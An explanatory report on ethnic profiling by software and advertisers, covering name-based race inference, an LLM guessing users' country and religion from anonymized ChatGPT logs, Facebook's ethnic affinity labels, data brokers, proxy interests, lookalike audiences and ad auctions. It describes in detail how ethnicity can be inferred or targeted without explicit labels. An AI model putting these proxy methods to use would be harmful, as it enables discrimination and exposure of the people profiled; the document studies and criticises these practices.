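An overall error rate doesn't show who the errors fall on. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals and compared how 19,924 of them described themselves with what software guessed from their names. Four programs guessed race correctly for between 47% and 86% of these scholars, even with partly correct guesses counted as correct.

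The best program was wrong about fewer than 10% of the White, Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean scholars. It was wrong about 55% to 80% of those who were Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern or North African, or who described themselves as "Other". About two-thirds of the scholars were White, so the 86% mostly reflects how well the program did on them.

Lockhart and colleagues argue that more data can't remove this gap, because some names carry little information about ethnicity. Slavery, for example, left Black and White Americans sharing many surnames. Surname changes at marriage also cause errors. Among the scholars whose race the program got wrong, 15% of the women had published under another surname, compared with 7% of the men.

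Adding an address makes the guesses more accurate but does not close the gap in error rates between groups. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) reports that BISG, the surname-and-address method, failed to identify 7.5% of White voters, 29.1% of Black voters and 30.3% of Hispanic voters in North Carolina. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) shows that using a fixed probability cut-off adds another bias. Names typical of some groups pass the cut-off more easily than names typical of others, so when the method is applied to scientific papers, it overstates the proportion of White authors.

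### What a chat history gives away

The fullest recent test of guesses from behaviour is Zaman and Garimella's *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), which examined how much a language model can infer about people from their ChatGPT histories after their statements about themselves are removed. In February 2026 they collected complete histories from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, recruited through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. The participants also gave their age, gender and country of residence.

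The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B, a freely available model, to find and remove every message in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. This left 1,057 users with enough messages to study. The same model then processed the remaining messages, wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, and guessed where each person lived, choosing from any country in the world.

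The model identified the correct country for 81% of users. Its F1 score was 0.86, averaged across countries and weighted by each country's number of users. Always answering "India", the largest group, would have scored 0.26, and a conventional classifier that used word frequencies and writing style scored 0.52.

| Country | Users | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 456 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
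| Brazil | 205 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Pakistan | 190 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The model identified nearly all the Indians but only about half the Pakistanis. Its "Pakistan" and "Nigeria" labels were almost always right, but they would probably be right less often in ordinary use, because the test included nobody from Bangladesh or Ghana whom the model could have mislabelled as Pakistani or Nigerian.

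The model got the country wrong for 200 people, placing 98 of them in the United States and 15 in the United Kingdom. The precision figure for India implies that it also assigned India to about 60 people from the other three countries. Nigerians and Pakistanis make up 140 of the 200, so the model often took them for Americans or Britons.

To see why, Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses about country, gender and age, and found four recurring stereotypes. The model treated technical skill as a sign of living in the West, and fluent English without local slang or currency as a sign of living in the United States. Many Brazilians avoided the second assumption because they wrote in Portuguese. The model also treated technical topics as a sign of being male and current interests as a sign of being young. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, and it didn't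 correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. The explanations alone would be weak evidence, because a model's stated reason is not always what produced its answer. But the errors follow the same pattern, so the stereotypes are a plausible cause.

The model identified the correct country for 59% of users from just the first 5% of their messages. More text usually improved accuracy, but for Brazilians accuracy fell from 94% with a quarter of their messages to 81% with all of them, for reasons that are unclear.

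The 0.86 may overstate how well the model guesses. The filter removed what people said about themselves but left other local clues, such as a currency, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers also removed place names. The participants were younger, more at ease with technology and more fluent in English than most people in their countries, which may have made them easier or harder to place. On the other hand, a company that runs a chatbot has the unfiltered messages. Of the 1.24 million donated messages, 34.5% contained personal information, broadly defined. About 2.4% of the messages with personal information, or some 10,000, concerned the writer's ethnicity or citizenship.

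### Religion, and why these are not ethnicity scores

A subgroup of 212 Indian participants also donated their Google and YouTube histories and stated their religion. The model guessed their religion from each source separately.

| Source | F1 for religion |
|---|---|
| YouTube searches | 0.83 |
| Google searches | 0.75 |
| YouTube videos watched | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT conversations | 0.71 |

YouTube searches gave the most accurate guesses because people searched for prayers, rituals and hymns by name. For people who hadn't done this, the model used other hints, such as searches for Pakistani or Indian dramas, or the use of Urdu or Hindi script. Viewing history is a weaker guide because families share screens and many videos play automatically.

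Zaman and Garimella give no baseline for religion. India is about 80% Hindu. If the same share of the 212 participants were Hindu, a program that answered "Hindu" every time would score 0.71, which matches the result for ChatGPT conversations. The 0.83 for YouTube searches would still be an improvement, but it is hard to say how large without knowing the participants' religious mix.

Country and religion are closely related to ethnicity but not the same. A Nigerian may be Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo, among many other groups. A Brazilian may have Japanese grandparents, and Indian Muslims belong to many ethnic communities. These figures are therefore not error rates for ethnicity. They do show that a model can infer such traits from conversations with people's descriptions of themselves removed, and that it does so much less well for some groups than for others.

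### Browsing that differs by race, and groups that do not reveal it

Data related to ethnicity does not necessarily reveal it every time the data is used. Google provided a good test with FLoC, a system it proposed in 2020 to replace third-party cookies in its Chrome browser. The browser would use the sites someone had visited over the past seven days to put them in a cohort of at least 2,000 people with similar browsing. Advertisers would see only the cohort's number instead of following individuals. Critics feared that the number would give clues to people's race or income.

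Berke and Calacci (2022), in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, ran the algorithm on a year of browsing data from 2017, from more than 90,000 devices in the United States. Each household had reported its race as White, Black, Asian or Other. Berke and Calacci first compared each racial group's browsing with that of the whole population. Each group's pattern of visits differed significantly for the 10 most visited sites and for every larger set up to the top 100. A randomly chosen group showed no such difference.

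The researchers then built 520 panels of about 22,000 devices each, which matched the US population by race and income, and sorted each panel into cohorts. A cohort failed the test if a racial group's share of it was more than 10 percentage points above that group's share of the panel. For Black users, who made up 13% of the panel, the limit was 23%. Some cohorts failed, but no more than would be expected by chance. The result held when the researchers changed the minimum cohort size, which they had set at 30 to suit the smaller panels.

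Berke and Calacci offer three possible explanations. The differences in browsing may be too small to shape the cohorts, the algorithm may group people by interests unrelated to race, or it may simply group people badly. The first is easy to believe, because they compared browsing across about two million weekly records, enough to make even a slight difference statistically significant. If the third is right, a better algorithm might reveal more. Their method is also less sensitive than a model trained to detect race. Kalimeri and colleagues trained such a model on a month of browsing and app use, and it could predict ethnicity better than chance.

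The finding holds for one cohort number in one week. A device's cohort number changed over time, and after four weeks more than 95% of the sequences in the data were unique. A tracker could therefore have followed a device from site to site and built an individual profile, as with third-party cookies. Google dropped FLoC in 2022.

### What would a correct answer be?

Every error rate so far compares a guess with an answer that someone treated as correct. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2019) argue that race has no stable "ground truth", the machine-learning term for the right answer that a model should reproduce. In their account, institutions and other people assign race to a person based on looks, ancestry, class and government policy. A racial label in a dataset therefore records that someone classified a person at a certain time and place. They want datasets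 to state who made each classification, when and under what circumstances.

One example is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones, and researchers argued at length about whether it was biased. The defendants' race came from the records of a Florida sheriff's office, and hardly anyone asked how the office had decided who was Black.

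The official categories have changed repeatedly. Under the US census categories that Benthall and Haynes list, an American born in 1865 with one Black grandparent would have been "mulatto" in 1880, "quadroon" in 1890, "Negro" in 1900, "mulatto" again in 1910 and "Negro" in 1930. Since 2000 people have been able to mark more than one race. KFF's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data* describes a new federal standard from 2024 that added a Middle Eastern or North African category. The previous standard counted these people as White, which is probably one reason why software that guesses ethnicity from names does so badly on them.

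Software that must pick one group also can't classify people of mixed background well. Hospital staff face a similar problem when they fill in forms. In one US emergency department, the records were wrong for all 15 non-Hispanic children in the sample whose parents described them as multiracial, according to *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity*. Fifteen children is a tiny sample, and the records have nothing to do with online profiling, but a classifier trained on records like these would learn the same mistakes.

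People's own answers about their ethnicity can change too. Benthall and Haynes cite research in which Americans' racial identification shifted after events such as going to prison or receiving welfare. Critics attribute these shifts to errors in the survey data. A study in Hungary found that people of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma when they were in economic hardship. If these findings are right, a profile that was correct when a company made it can go out of date.

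The US census categories have become a common standard, including in places they don't fit. A Latin American of European descent becomes "Hispanic" on moving to the United States, and may find the word unfamiliar. Lockhart and colleagues point out that the label "African American" can't describe how people in Africa are classified by race. Software built on American data will put a user in Lagos or Lima into an American category.

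Error rates are still meaningful, but only if we know what the guesses were compared with. The Facebook model learned from researchers' judgements of people in photographs, while the scholars in the survey of names described themselves. Those two kinds of description can differ for the same person, and which one matters depends on the question. Lockhart and colleagues note that name software measures how outsiders would read a name. It is therefore suited to studying whether journal editors turn down authors with East Asian names, but not how those authors identify.

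### The harm of a right guess and of a wrong one

A correct guess can harm people by exposing something they had kept to themselves, and a wrong one by assigning them an identity that isn't theirs. Zaman and Garimella found both in the same data, where the model exposed users who fitted its assumptions and misclassified many who didn't. In the invented example of 1,000 users, the classifier exposes 45 people and assigns 95 others an identity that isn't theirs. A more accurate classifier would mislabel fewer people but expose more.

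A guess can put someone in danger even if it is wrong. Kosinski and colleagues give the example of a US retailer that predicted from shopping records which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. In a culture that punishes pregnancy outside marriage, they write, such offers could endanger an unmarried woman whether or not she was pregnant. Similarly, if someone bought a list of people predicted to belong to an ethnic group in order to threaten or exclude them, the 95 people listed by mistake would be at risk along with the 45 listed correctly.

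According to Lockhart and colleagues, some people care a great deal about having their race recognised correctly, while others depend on passing as a member of another group to get education or freedoms they would otherwise be denied. Going unrecognised can also harm people. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* reports that poor ethnicity data in Scottish health records hid a 68% higher risk from COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers.

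Zaman and Garimella asked their 212 Indian participants for their caste but did not test how accurately the model could guess it, because they feared that doing so might legitimise caste profiling. They have left that test for a separate study with more safeguards.

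## Who labels people by ethnicity, and what do they say it is for?

Most of the companies known to label people by ethnicity do so to sell advertising. Facebook's ethnic affinity labels are the best-documented case, because journalists could test the same advertising tool that customers used. Data brokers sell similar labels to other businesses, but the public knows much less about these, and most of what it knows comes from regulators.

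### Facebook's labels and who got them

Facebook told MarTech that it launched a Hispanic label in the United States in November 2014 and added African American and Asian American labels in 2015 (*Facebook's racial targeting isn't new, bad or always illegal despite renewed attention*). It assigned people to these groups based on their likes, language and group memberships. A user might be placed in the African American group for liking the television channel BET or the magazine *Essence*, and in the Hispanic group for switching the site to Spanish, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Facebook engaging in racial profiling for advertisers?*. In 2020 a spokesperson said that Facebook also used activity outside its app, such as purchase history and device use, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook limits ad targeting some marketers linked to race* (2020).

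Facebook's 2016 sales slides, *Marketing to a Multicultural Nation*, listed 31 million monthly users in the Hispanic group, more than 20 million in the African American group and 7.2 million in the Asian American group. Advertisers could narrow the Hispanic group to 13 million people who mainly used Spanish, 7 million who mainly used English, or 11 million who used both.

Facebook had no label for white users. In *Facebook tracks your "ethnic affinity" — unless you're white* (2016), a company representative told VICE News that advertisers had not asked for one, because they thought of white people as the "general market". The reporter pointed out that white people were a minority in California, where Facebook has its headquarters. *Facebook Assigns 'Ethnic Identities' for More Than Just Movie Trailers* (Brueck, 2016) mentions a fourth group, "non-multicultural", which in practice meant everyone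 else. Advertisers could reach a mostly white audience by excluding the three labelled groups, but had no equivalent way to exclude white people.

### Three trailers for one film

The labels got little public attention until March 2016, when executives from Universal and Facebook talked about the *Straight Outta Compton* campaign at South by Southwest, a festival in Texas. The film is about N.W.A., a rap group from Compton, California. Doug Neil, who ran digital marketing at Universal, said the "general population" did not know the group, but knew one member, Ice Cube, as an actor and another, Dr. Dre, as the face of Beats headphones. The trailer for that audience therefore presented the film as the story of the two men's rise to fame. The trailer for Black users opened with the group's name. Hispanic users got a third version with quotes in Spanish, according to Uproxx's *You May Have Been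 Shown 'Straight Outta Compton' Trailers Specifically Tailored*.

Phan and Wark (2021), in *What personalisation can do for you!*, compared the first two trailers and found differences beyond background knowledge. The general trailer used the slogan "The World's Most Dangerous Group" and focused on guns and clashes with police. The trailer for Black users used the slogan "In the most dangerous place in America, their voices changed the world". It showed police brutality, including the beating of the Black motorist Rodney King, and music as a form of protest. Phan and Wark concluded that the first trailer presented Black men as a threat, while the second presented them as people living under threat. This is an interpretation, but the two slogans support it.

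### ProPublica's test advert

In October 2016 ProPublica bought an advert in Facebook's housing categories, aimed it at people looking for a home, and excluded everyone with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinity. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. John Relman, a civil rights lawyer, called the exclusion options "massively illegal". Facebook replied that its rules prohibited discrimination and that advertisers needed to exclude groups to test their campaigns, for example by running an English advert without the Hispanic group and comparing it with a Spanish version.

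ProPublica later clarified that the advert promoted a renters' forum about illegally high rents, not housing itself. MarTech argued that Facebook had therefore not approved an illegal housing advert, and that Facebook could not tell from one advert whether the same advertiser was inviting the excluded groups with another. ProPublica had shown that an advertiser could exclude these groups, but had not caught a landlord doing so. Stronger evidence came from a 20-month investigation by Washington State, which Zang describes in *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*. The state's investigators bought test adverts and also found real ones that excluded protected groups.

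Facebook responded to ProPublica within weeks. In *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity*, Egan (2016), its head of privacy, announced that Facebook would disable the labels for adverts it identified as offering housing, employment or credit. The same day, the VICE News reporter bought an advert for an invented college fair about scholarships and excluded the same three groups. Facebook approved it immediately, and it was still running after the weekend. Facebook said it needed time to build its new tools, but the three restricted areas did not include scholarship fairs.

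### From new rules to removal

In *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* (February 2017), Facebook promised stricter enforcement. Advertisers had to certify that they were not discriminating, and software would look for housing, employment and credit adverts that used the labels. Facebook also changed the name "ethnic affinity" to "multicultural affinity", which had already appeared in its marketing, and moved the category from the "Demographics" menu to "Behaviors".

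ProPublica repeated its test in November 2017 with several housing adverts, excluding groups such as African Americans, mothers of high school pupils and Spanish speakers. Facebook approved every advert within three minutes and later called this "a failure in our enforcement". On 1 December it stopped letting advertisers exclude multicultural affinity groups from any advert, as it recorded in *Removed Exclusion Targeting of Multicultural Affinity Segments for Ads* (2017). Advertisers could still target those groups.

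Zang describes how Facebook added further restrictions after legal pressure. In July 2018 it signed a binding agreement with Washington State and paid $90,000 in costs and fees. A month later it announced that it would remove about 5,000 other options related to ethnicity or religion, such as "Native American culture" and "Passover". In March 2019 it settled lawsuits by civil rights groups and agreed to create a separate system, without the affinity labels, for housing, employment and credit adverts.

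Even so, in 2020 Jeremy Merrill, a reporter at The Markup, found a Wisconsin care agency's job advert aimed at people under 55 with an African American affinity. Facebook took it down when he asked about it. The Markup's *Facebook Quietly Ends Racial Ad Profiling* (2020) reports that a week later, on 11 August, the company announced the end of the labels in a post on its business pages. Facebook said it was removing options that few advertisers used, and told advertisers to try others "such as language or culture". Julia Angwin, who had led the reporting at ProPublica and then at The Markup, thought the company was perhaps admitting that it could not prevent misuse. Advertisers could still use a proxy for the old label by choosing people interested in "African American Culture", a category Facebook based on the pages people followed and the adverts they clicked.

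### What Facebook and advertisers said the labels were for

One of Facebook's two defences of the labels was that they helped people see relevant adverts. Martinez, the company's head of multicultural marketing, wrote in *Driving Relevance and Inclusion with Multicultural Marketing* that most adverts he saw in traditional media were for people who did not look like him or speak Spanish, and that he found the constant reminder of this marginalising. With the labels, a charity could tell people interested in the Hispanic community about a careers fair, and a shop could advertise hair products for Black women to the people most likely to want them.

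Martinez also defended excluding groups. The hair-care shop might not want to pay to reach people who had no use for its products. A company that had made an advert for one community might want to keep that community from seeing its generic advert. He distinguished these cases from a landlord refusing to rent to Black people, which the law and Facebook's rules both forbade.

The second defence was that an affinity is not an ethnicity. Facebook told advertisers that the labels described people "interested in and likely to respond well to multicultural content". Center for Digital Democracy's *So-Called "affinity" Marketing is Really Racial and Ethnic Profiling and Targeting* reproduces Facebook material with similar wording, in which the company said it had not designed the Hispanic group to identify people who were ethnically Hispanic.

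Advertisers also had a practical reason to use the labels. MarTech gave the example of Bevel, which makes razors for Black men, who get razor bumps far more often than white men do. A small firm like this wastes less money if it can find likely customers, although MarTech did not know whether Bevel used the labels. Facebook's own example was a car maker that runs one advert in Spanish and another with Black actors. AdExchanger's *Facebook Eliminates 5,000 Ad Targeting Options To Pull The Plug On Prejudice* reported in 2018 that multicultural targeting was an important part of many clients' data strategy.

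The language argument is weaker than it looks. Only the Hispanic label had language subgroups, although Asian Americans speak many languages, and advertisers already had a separate language setting, as Consumerist's *Facebook Allows Advertisers To Exclude Users Based On "Ethnic Affinity"* pointed out. An advertiser who wanted Spanish speakers could have chosen Spanish there. When the outlet asked why Spanish was the only language on offer within the labels, Facebook would not answer directly, according to Consumerist's *Facebook Tweaks Its "Ethnic Affinity" Advertising Feature To Address Discrimination Concerns* (2016). The relevance argument is stronger, but it mostly justifies choosing an audience. It gives little reason to exclude one, and from December 2017 Facebook itself treated the two differently.

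### Was affinity really different from ethnicity?

When Facebook sold the labels, it often dropped the distinction between belonging to an ethnic group and liking content associated with it. In *Marketing to a Multicultural Nation*, it suggested that car dealers advertise to "All Hispanics" living within five miles of the showroom and take their calls on a "Hispanic phone line". It also credited a campaign for the beer brand Tecate with reaching 93% of Hispanic men aged 21 to 34.

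In January 2020, Zang measured how well the labels matched ethnicity. He used the voter register of North Carolina, where people state their race and ethnicity when they register. He uploaded a list of voters from one racial or ethnic group to Facebook's advertising tool and noted its estimate of how many of them an advert could reach in a day. He then added an affinity label and noted how far the estimate fell.

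| Label | Share of the named group reached | Share of the comparison group reached | Voters reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 43% of Black voters | 39% of White voters | 150,000 Black, 428,000 White |
| Hispanic | 27.3% of Hispanic voters | 0.5% of non-Hispanic voters | 15,000 Hispanic, 6,400 non-Hispanic |
| Asian American | 8.9% of Asian voters | 0.1% of White voters | About 1,600 of each |

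The African American label hardly distinguished Black voters from White ones. It covered 87 million users nationally, about two and a half times the number of Black adults in the United States. The Hispanic label missed nearly three-quarters of Hispanic voters, but about 70% of the people it covered were Hispanic. An advertiser using "affinity" as a stand-in for ethnicity would therefore have found the Hispanic label fairly useful and the African American label of little use.

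These figures come from one state, and Facebook's estimates are rounded. They also may not describe the labels in 2016, when Facebook put the African American group at just over 20 million people. By 2020, either the group had become much broader or Facebook was counting it differently. Facebook was already mislabelling people by 2015, when two ProPublica journalists, Surya Mattu and Terry Parris Jr., found that it had given them an African American affinity, although neither is Black.

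### How advertisers used them

Facebook did not publish which adverts used the labels, so two researchers made fake accounts to find out. Vincent Toubiana of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, did the study with Yannis Spiliopoulos, a doctoral student, during a fellowship at the FTC. In *A look at the use of « Ethnic Affinities » by advertisers*, published on the CNIL's website, Toubiana (2017) said the study was his own work and did not represent the view of either agency.

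The researchers used a Facebook tool for advertisers to list the pages that members of each affinity group liked most. They then set up 20 accounts for each of the three groups and had each account like ten pages picked at random from its group's list. Another 20 accounts liked pages that were popular across Facebook. The researchers varied the accounts' age and gender at random and collected the adverts each one received.

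The clearest pattern was in the Hispanic accounts. They received adverts from the phone company Verizon for prepaid plans, some in Spanish or offering unlimited calls to Mexico. The other accounts received Verizon adverts for postpaid plans, which customers pay for after using them. The African American accounts received adverts for a dress shop and a news page with posts about missing President Obama. The Asian American accounts received an advert from an insurance agent.

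Facebook argues that targeting makes ads more relevant, and some customers may want a plan with free calls to Mexico. But Toubiana worried that targeting could also lead to different prices, or leave some groups unaware of better offers. His experiment doesn't show which was happening at Verizon, because he did not compare the value of the plans.

*Do Facebook Users Receive Different Ads Based on Their Ethnic Affinity*, by Spiliopoulos and Toubiana, can't prove that Verizon chose the Hispanic label. The researchers linked the adverts to the pages the accounts liked. If people in a group also tend to like pages about education, an advertiser targeting an interest in education would produce the same pattern. Facebook had also disabled some of the accounts, and others began receiving adverts at different times. Still, the researchers' statistical tests made chance an unlikely explanation for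 most of the Verizon adverts.

Some buyers had political aims. Zang cites research on the 3,519 adverts that Facebook gave to Congress during the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Seventeen of the adverts used the African American label. Interests such as Martin Luther King and African-American history were among the options the Russian buyers used most.

### The reply that behaviour can produce race

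Phan and Wark reject Facebook's distinction between affinity and race. Following the media scholar Wendy Chun, they ask what race does rather than what it is. Facebook grouped people who behaved alike, without needing to know their ancestry. It gave the groups names close to those on a census form, and let advertisers show them different films or exclude them from housing adverts. Phan and Wark argue that a category used this way functions as race, with clicks and likes taking the place of ancestry.

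They also argue that personalisation relies on data about other people, because a platform has too little data on any one user to predict what they will click and so also uses what similar users have done. Sorting people into groups is therefore part of how the system works, and removing three labels does not stop it.

Zang's figures partly support and partly weaken this argument. The 87 million people given the African American label in 2020 included more White voters than Black voters, so the label was a poor substitute for race as Americans ordinarily use the word. But Phan and Wark say that the platform makes new groups rather than copying existing communities, and the people given this label look like one of those new groups. A White person in it could still get adverts that a company had designed for Black customers.

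Their broader claim, that personalisation is discriminatory by nature, is harder to accept. They use "discriminate" to mean both telling things apart and treating people unjustly, and the first does not always lead to the second. For example, a system can separate people who like cake from people who like yoga without treating anyone unjustly. Whether the sorting harms an ethnic group depends on how closely it matches ethnicity and on what each group then receives.

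### What data brokers have sold

Data brokers have been more willing than Facebook to name ethnicity outright. One marketing company claimed to identify 158 ethnicities, with finer divisions for Hispanic and African American people, according to a *New York Times* profile quoted in Upturn's *Facebook, race, and ads*. Nobody has published a test of how accurate this was. Other labels, like "Urban Scramble", only hinted at ethnicity.

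The most detailed recent case is Mobilewalla, the broker that the FTC accused of keeping data from advertising auctions it had lost. The FTC alleged that the company collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations between January 2018 and June 2020, then drew virtual boundaries around places such as pregnancy centres and state capitols and recorded which phones went inside. *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024) listed some of the segments it sold, including "Hispanic churchgoers", pregnant women and workers taking part in union organising.

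Mobilewalla's report on the George Floyd protests covered Atlanta, Los Angeles, Minneapolis and New York, according to MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From Collecting RTB Location Data*. The FTC did not explain in its announcement how the company estimated the protesters' race. Mobilewalla may have used the neighbourhoods where they lived, which BISG also uses. Khan also wrote that Mobilewalla had passed location data to organisations that used it to track protesters and to try to identify labour organisers.

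Mobilewalla settled in December 2024, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC later finalized the order, which bars the company from selling sensitive location data and from keeping auction data for any purpose except bidding. None of the terms the agency announced forbids estimating someone's ethnicity from other records.

The commissioners voted 4–1 for the case, but two of the five did not accept that Mobilewalla had broken the law by sorting people into segments. Melissa Holyoak, who voted against, wrote that there was "nothing intrinsically unfair" about putting people into sensitive categories based on location data. Khan replied that Holyoak, in another case the same day, had called the sale of segments tied to religion, politics and health unfair. Holyoak also accused Khan of using a settlement to pursue policies that Congress had not authorised. Andrew Ferguson supported the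 charge about auction data but not the one about segments.

### Who holds the data now

Companies that bid in advertising auctions still receive a lot of data they could use to guess people's ethnicity. Khan cited an estimate by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that auctions broadcast what the average US internet user is doing online 747 times a day. It is unknown how many bidders keep and analyse this data as Mobilewalla did. Mobilewalla was the first company the FTC had pursued over auction data.

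Meta no longer sells the affinity labels but still holds the likes, group memberships and language settings they were based on. ProPublica reported that, under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta also estimates the race or ethnicity of people who see housing adverts, to check for bias.

Chatbots are a newer source of data. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which adverts and posts they see, starting that December. It said it would not use conversations about certain topics, including racial or ethnic origin, to show adverts. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and said it would not share users' conversations with advertisers.

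Neither promise rules out inferring ethnicity. Someone who asks an assistant for a jollof rice recipe and the price of a flight to Lagos has not discussed their ethnic origin, but has given two clues to it. Zaman and Garimella's work on ChatGPT histories tested what a model can infer from such clues, not what any company does with its users' chats, so ethnic profiling for chatbot adverts is possible but not documented. Keeping conversations from advertisers would not prevent such profiling, because advertisers do not need to read them. When Facebook sold the affinity labels, it gave advertisers access to the group without giving them a list of names.

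## Can people be treated differently by ethnicity when no one labels them?

Facebook users can get different adverts depending on their ethnicity even when nobody has given them an ethnic label. In ad targeting, an advertiser can pick an audience by a proxy, such as an interest far more common in one ethnic group. In ad delivery, the platform can predict who in that audience will respond and show the advert mainly to them. The main tests on ethnicity come from the United States, where researchers can use public voter registers that record race.

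### Rebuilding a label from interests and lists

*Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (Speicher, Ali and colleagues, 2018) examined the three ways Facebook let advertisers choose an audience. An advertiser could pick people by attributes such as their interests, upload a list of named people, or ask Facebook to find more people like those on a list. The researchers built audiences in Facebook's advertising tool and compared its estimates of how many people each contained, without placing any adverts.

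They measured how skewed an audience was with a ratio:

representation ratio = share of the group's members who are in the audience / share of everyone else who is in the audience

If an advertiser targets 30% of Black users and 20% of other users, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio below 1 means that the advertiser targets a smaller share of the group than of other users, and the researchers then invert it, so that 0.5 becomes 2. They call an audience discriminatory if the result is above 1.25, a limit based on the "80% rule", a rough US test for discrimination in hiring. The measure is based on who is in the audience, not on the advertiser's intentions. It also depends on whom the advert is for, since a mostly male audience is unremarkable for men's clothes but not for well-paid jobs. In their tests, the researchers assumed that an advert was equally relevant to every ethnic group.

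Facebook had more than 1,100 ready-made attributes for its US users. To find out which could serve as proxies for race, Speicher and colleagues checked how many North Carolina voters of each race had each attribute. Zang later applied the same method to the affinity labels.

| Attribute | Group | How common in the group, relative to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| African American affinity | Black | 7.06 times |
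| Politics: very liberal | Black | 6.44 times |
| Interest in online games | Black | 4.91 times |
| Interest in mountain biking | Black | 0.35 times |
| Politics: very conservative | White | 5.19 times |
| Interest in hiking | White | 2.27 times |
| Interest in vegetarianism | Asian | 2.23 times |

The "very liberal" attribute was almost as strongly linked to being Black as the affinity label, which Facebook had by then barred from housing, job and credit adverts. An advertiser who chose people interested in mountain biking would have reached Black voters about a third as often as other voters. But only 12% of the voters had the "very liberal" attribute, so an advertiser who used it to find Black customers would have missed most of them.

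A proxy's strength can also change. By 2020, when Zang tested it, the African American label hardly distinguished Black voters from White ones.

Advertisers could also choose from hundreds of thousands of interests, many of them more specific than the affinity labels. Of the people interested in the website BlackNews.com, 89% had an African American affinity, compared with 16% of US Facebook users. Of those interested in *Hoa Hoc Tro*, a Vietnamese magazine, 95% had an Asian American affinity, compared with 3.4% of US users. Advertisers did not need to know such titles in advance, because Facebook's tool suggested related interests. In a political example, Speicher and colleagues started with "Fox", whose audience was 37% conservative, and followed the suggestions for six steps to reach *The Sean Hannity Show*, whose audience was 95% conservative.

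An even simpler method is to upload a list of people. The researchers uploaded the names, locations and phone numbers of 10,000 randomly chosen Black voters, and Facebook estimated that an advertiser could reach 6,300 of them. The file did not list their race. A ban on ethnic labels would not prevent this, and a platform that checks only the uploaded file would struggle to notice that the people on it share an ethnicity.

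### Lookalike audiences

A lookalike audience is a group of people who resemble those on a list the advertiser supplies, usually its existing customers. Facebook ranks the users in a country by how similar they are to the people on the list, and the advertiser targets the closest few per cent.

Speicher and colleagues asked for US lookalikes of 10,000 Black voters from North Carolina, in bands of about 4.2 million people each, and the two closest bands had almost the same skew as the original list. An African American affinity label was 5.5 times as common on the list as among US users overall, 5.2 times as common in the closest band and 5.1 times in the next. Roughly four in five people in the closest band therefore had the label. Hispanic affinity stayed at about a fifth of its national rate.

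The researchers did the same with lists of White, Asian and Hispanic voters. The skew shrank as the bands became less similar to the original list, but only one lookalike audience, the closest band for White voters, fell below the 1.25 limit.

An advertiser could produce such an audience without anyone involved thinking about ethnicity. For example, a shop whose customers are mostly White, perhaps because of where its branches are, may upload its customer list and ask for more people like them.

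One weakness of this evidence is that Speicher and colleagues measured the skew with Facebook's own affinity labels. If Facebook used those labels to match people, dropping them might have reduced the skew. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) describes a better test, which used voters' self-reported race. A lookalike audience built from 10,000 Black voters contained 61% of a separate list of about 900,000 Black voters, but only 16% of an equally long list of White voters. The researchers also tested Special Ad audiences, which Facebook offered as a replacement for housing, job and credit adverts after it settled with civil rights groups in 2019. These were skewed in much the same way, though perhaps slightly less. The researchers called their results suggestive, because most people in the audiences probably lived outside North Carolina, where they could not check anyone's race.

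Meta no longer allows lookalike audiences for housing, job and credit adverts but still offers them for other adverts, according to *Profiling by Proxy* (Dent, 2025), a report for the Open Rights Group, a UK digital rights organisation.

### How the auction turns a small difference into a large one

An advertiser who avoids every proxy and chooses a balanced audience still doesn't decide who in that audience sees the advert. Each time Facebook has space to fill on someone's screen, it holds an auction among the adverts whose audiences include that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

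total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is a prediction by Meta's AI models of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. The quality score is an estimate of how good the advert's images and text are. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Meta bid for them, so Meta's software usually determines all three numbers.

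In an invented example, an employer is willing to pay $2 for a click on a job advert and wants to reach two groups of 1,000 people. The model predicts that 1.1% of group A and 0.9% of group B will click. For both groups, the highest total value among competing adverts varies evenly between 2 and 3 cents.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted click rate | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Bid × predicted click rate | 2.2 cents | 1.8 cents |
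| Quality score | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Total value | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |
| People who see the advert | 700 | 300 |

A difference of 0.2 percentage points in the prediction gives group A 70% of the views. The auction magnifies the difference because an advert that loses narrowly does not appear. If the best competing advert were always worth 2.5 cents, everyone in group A would see the job advert and nobody in group B would. If the best competing advert were always worth 2 cents, everyone in both groups would see the job advert.

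The model can calculate 1.1% and 0.9% from the pages people have liked and the adverts they have clicked on, without any record of who belongs to which group. These likes and clicks differ between ethnic groups, as the Facebook Likes study showed.

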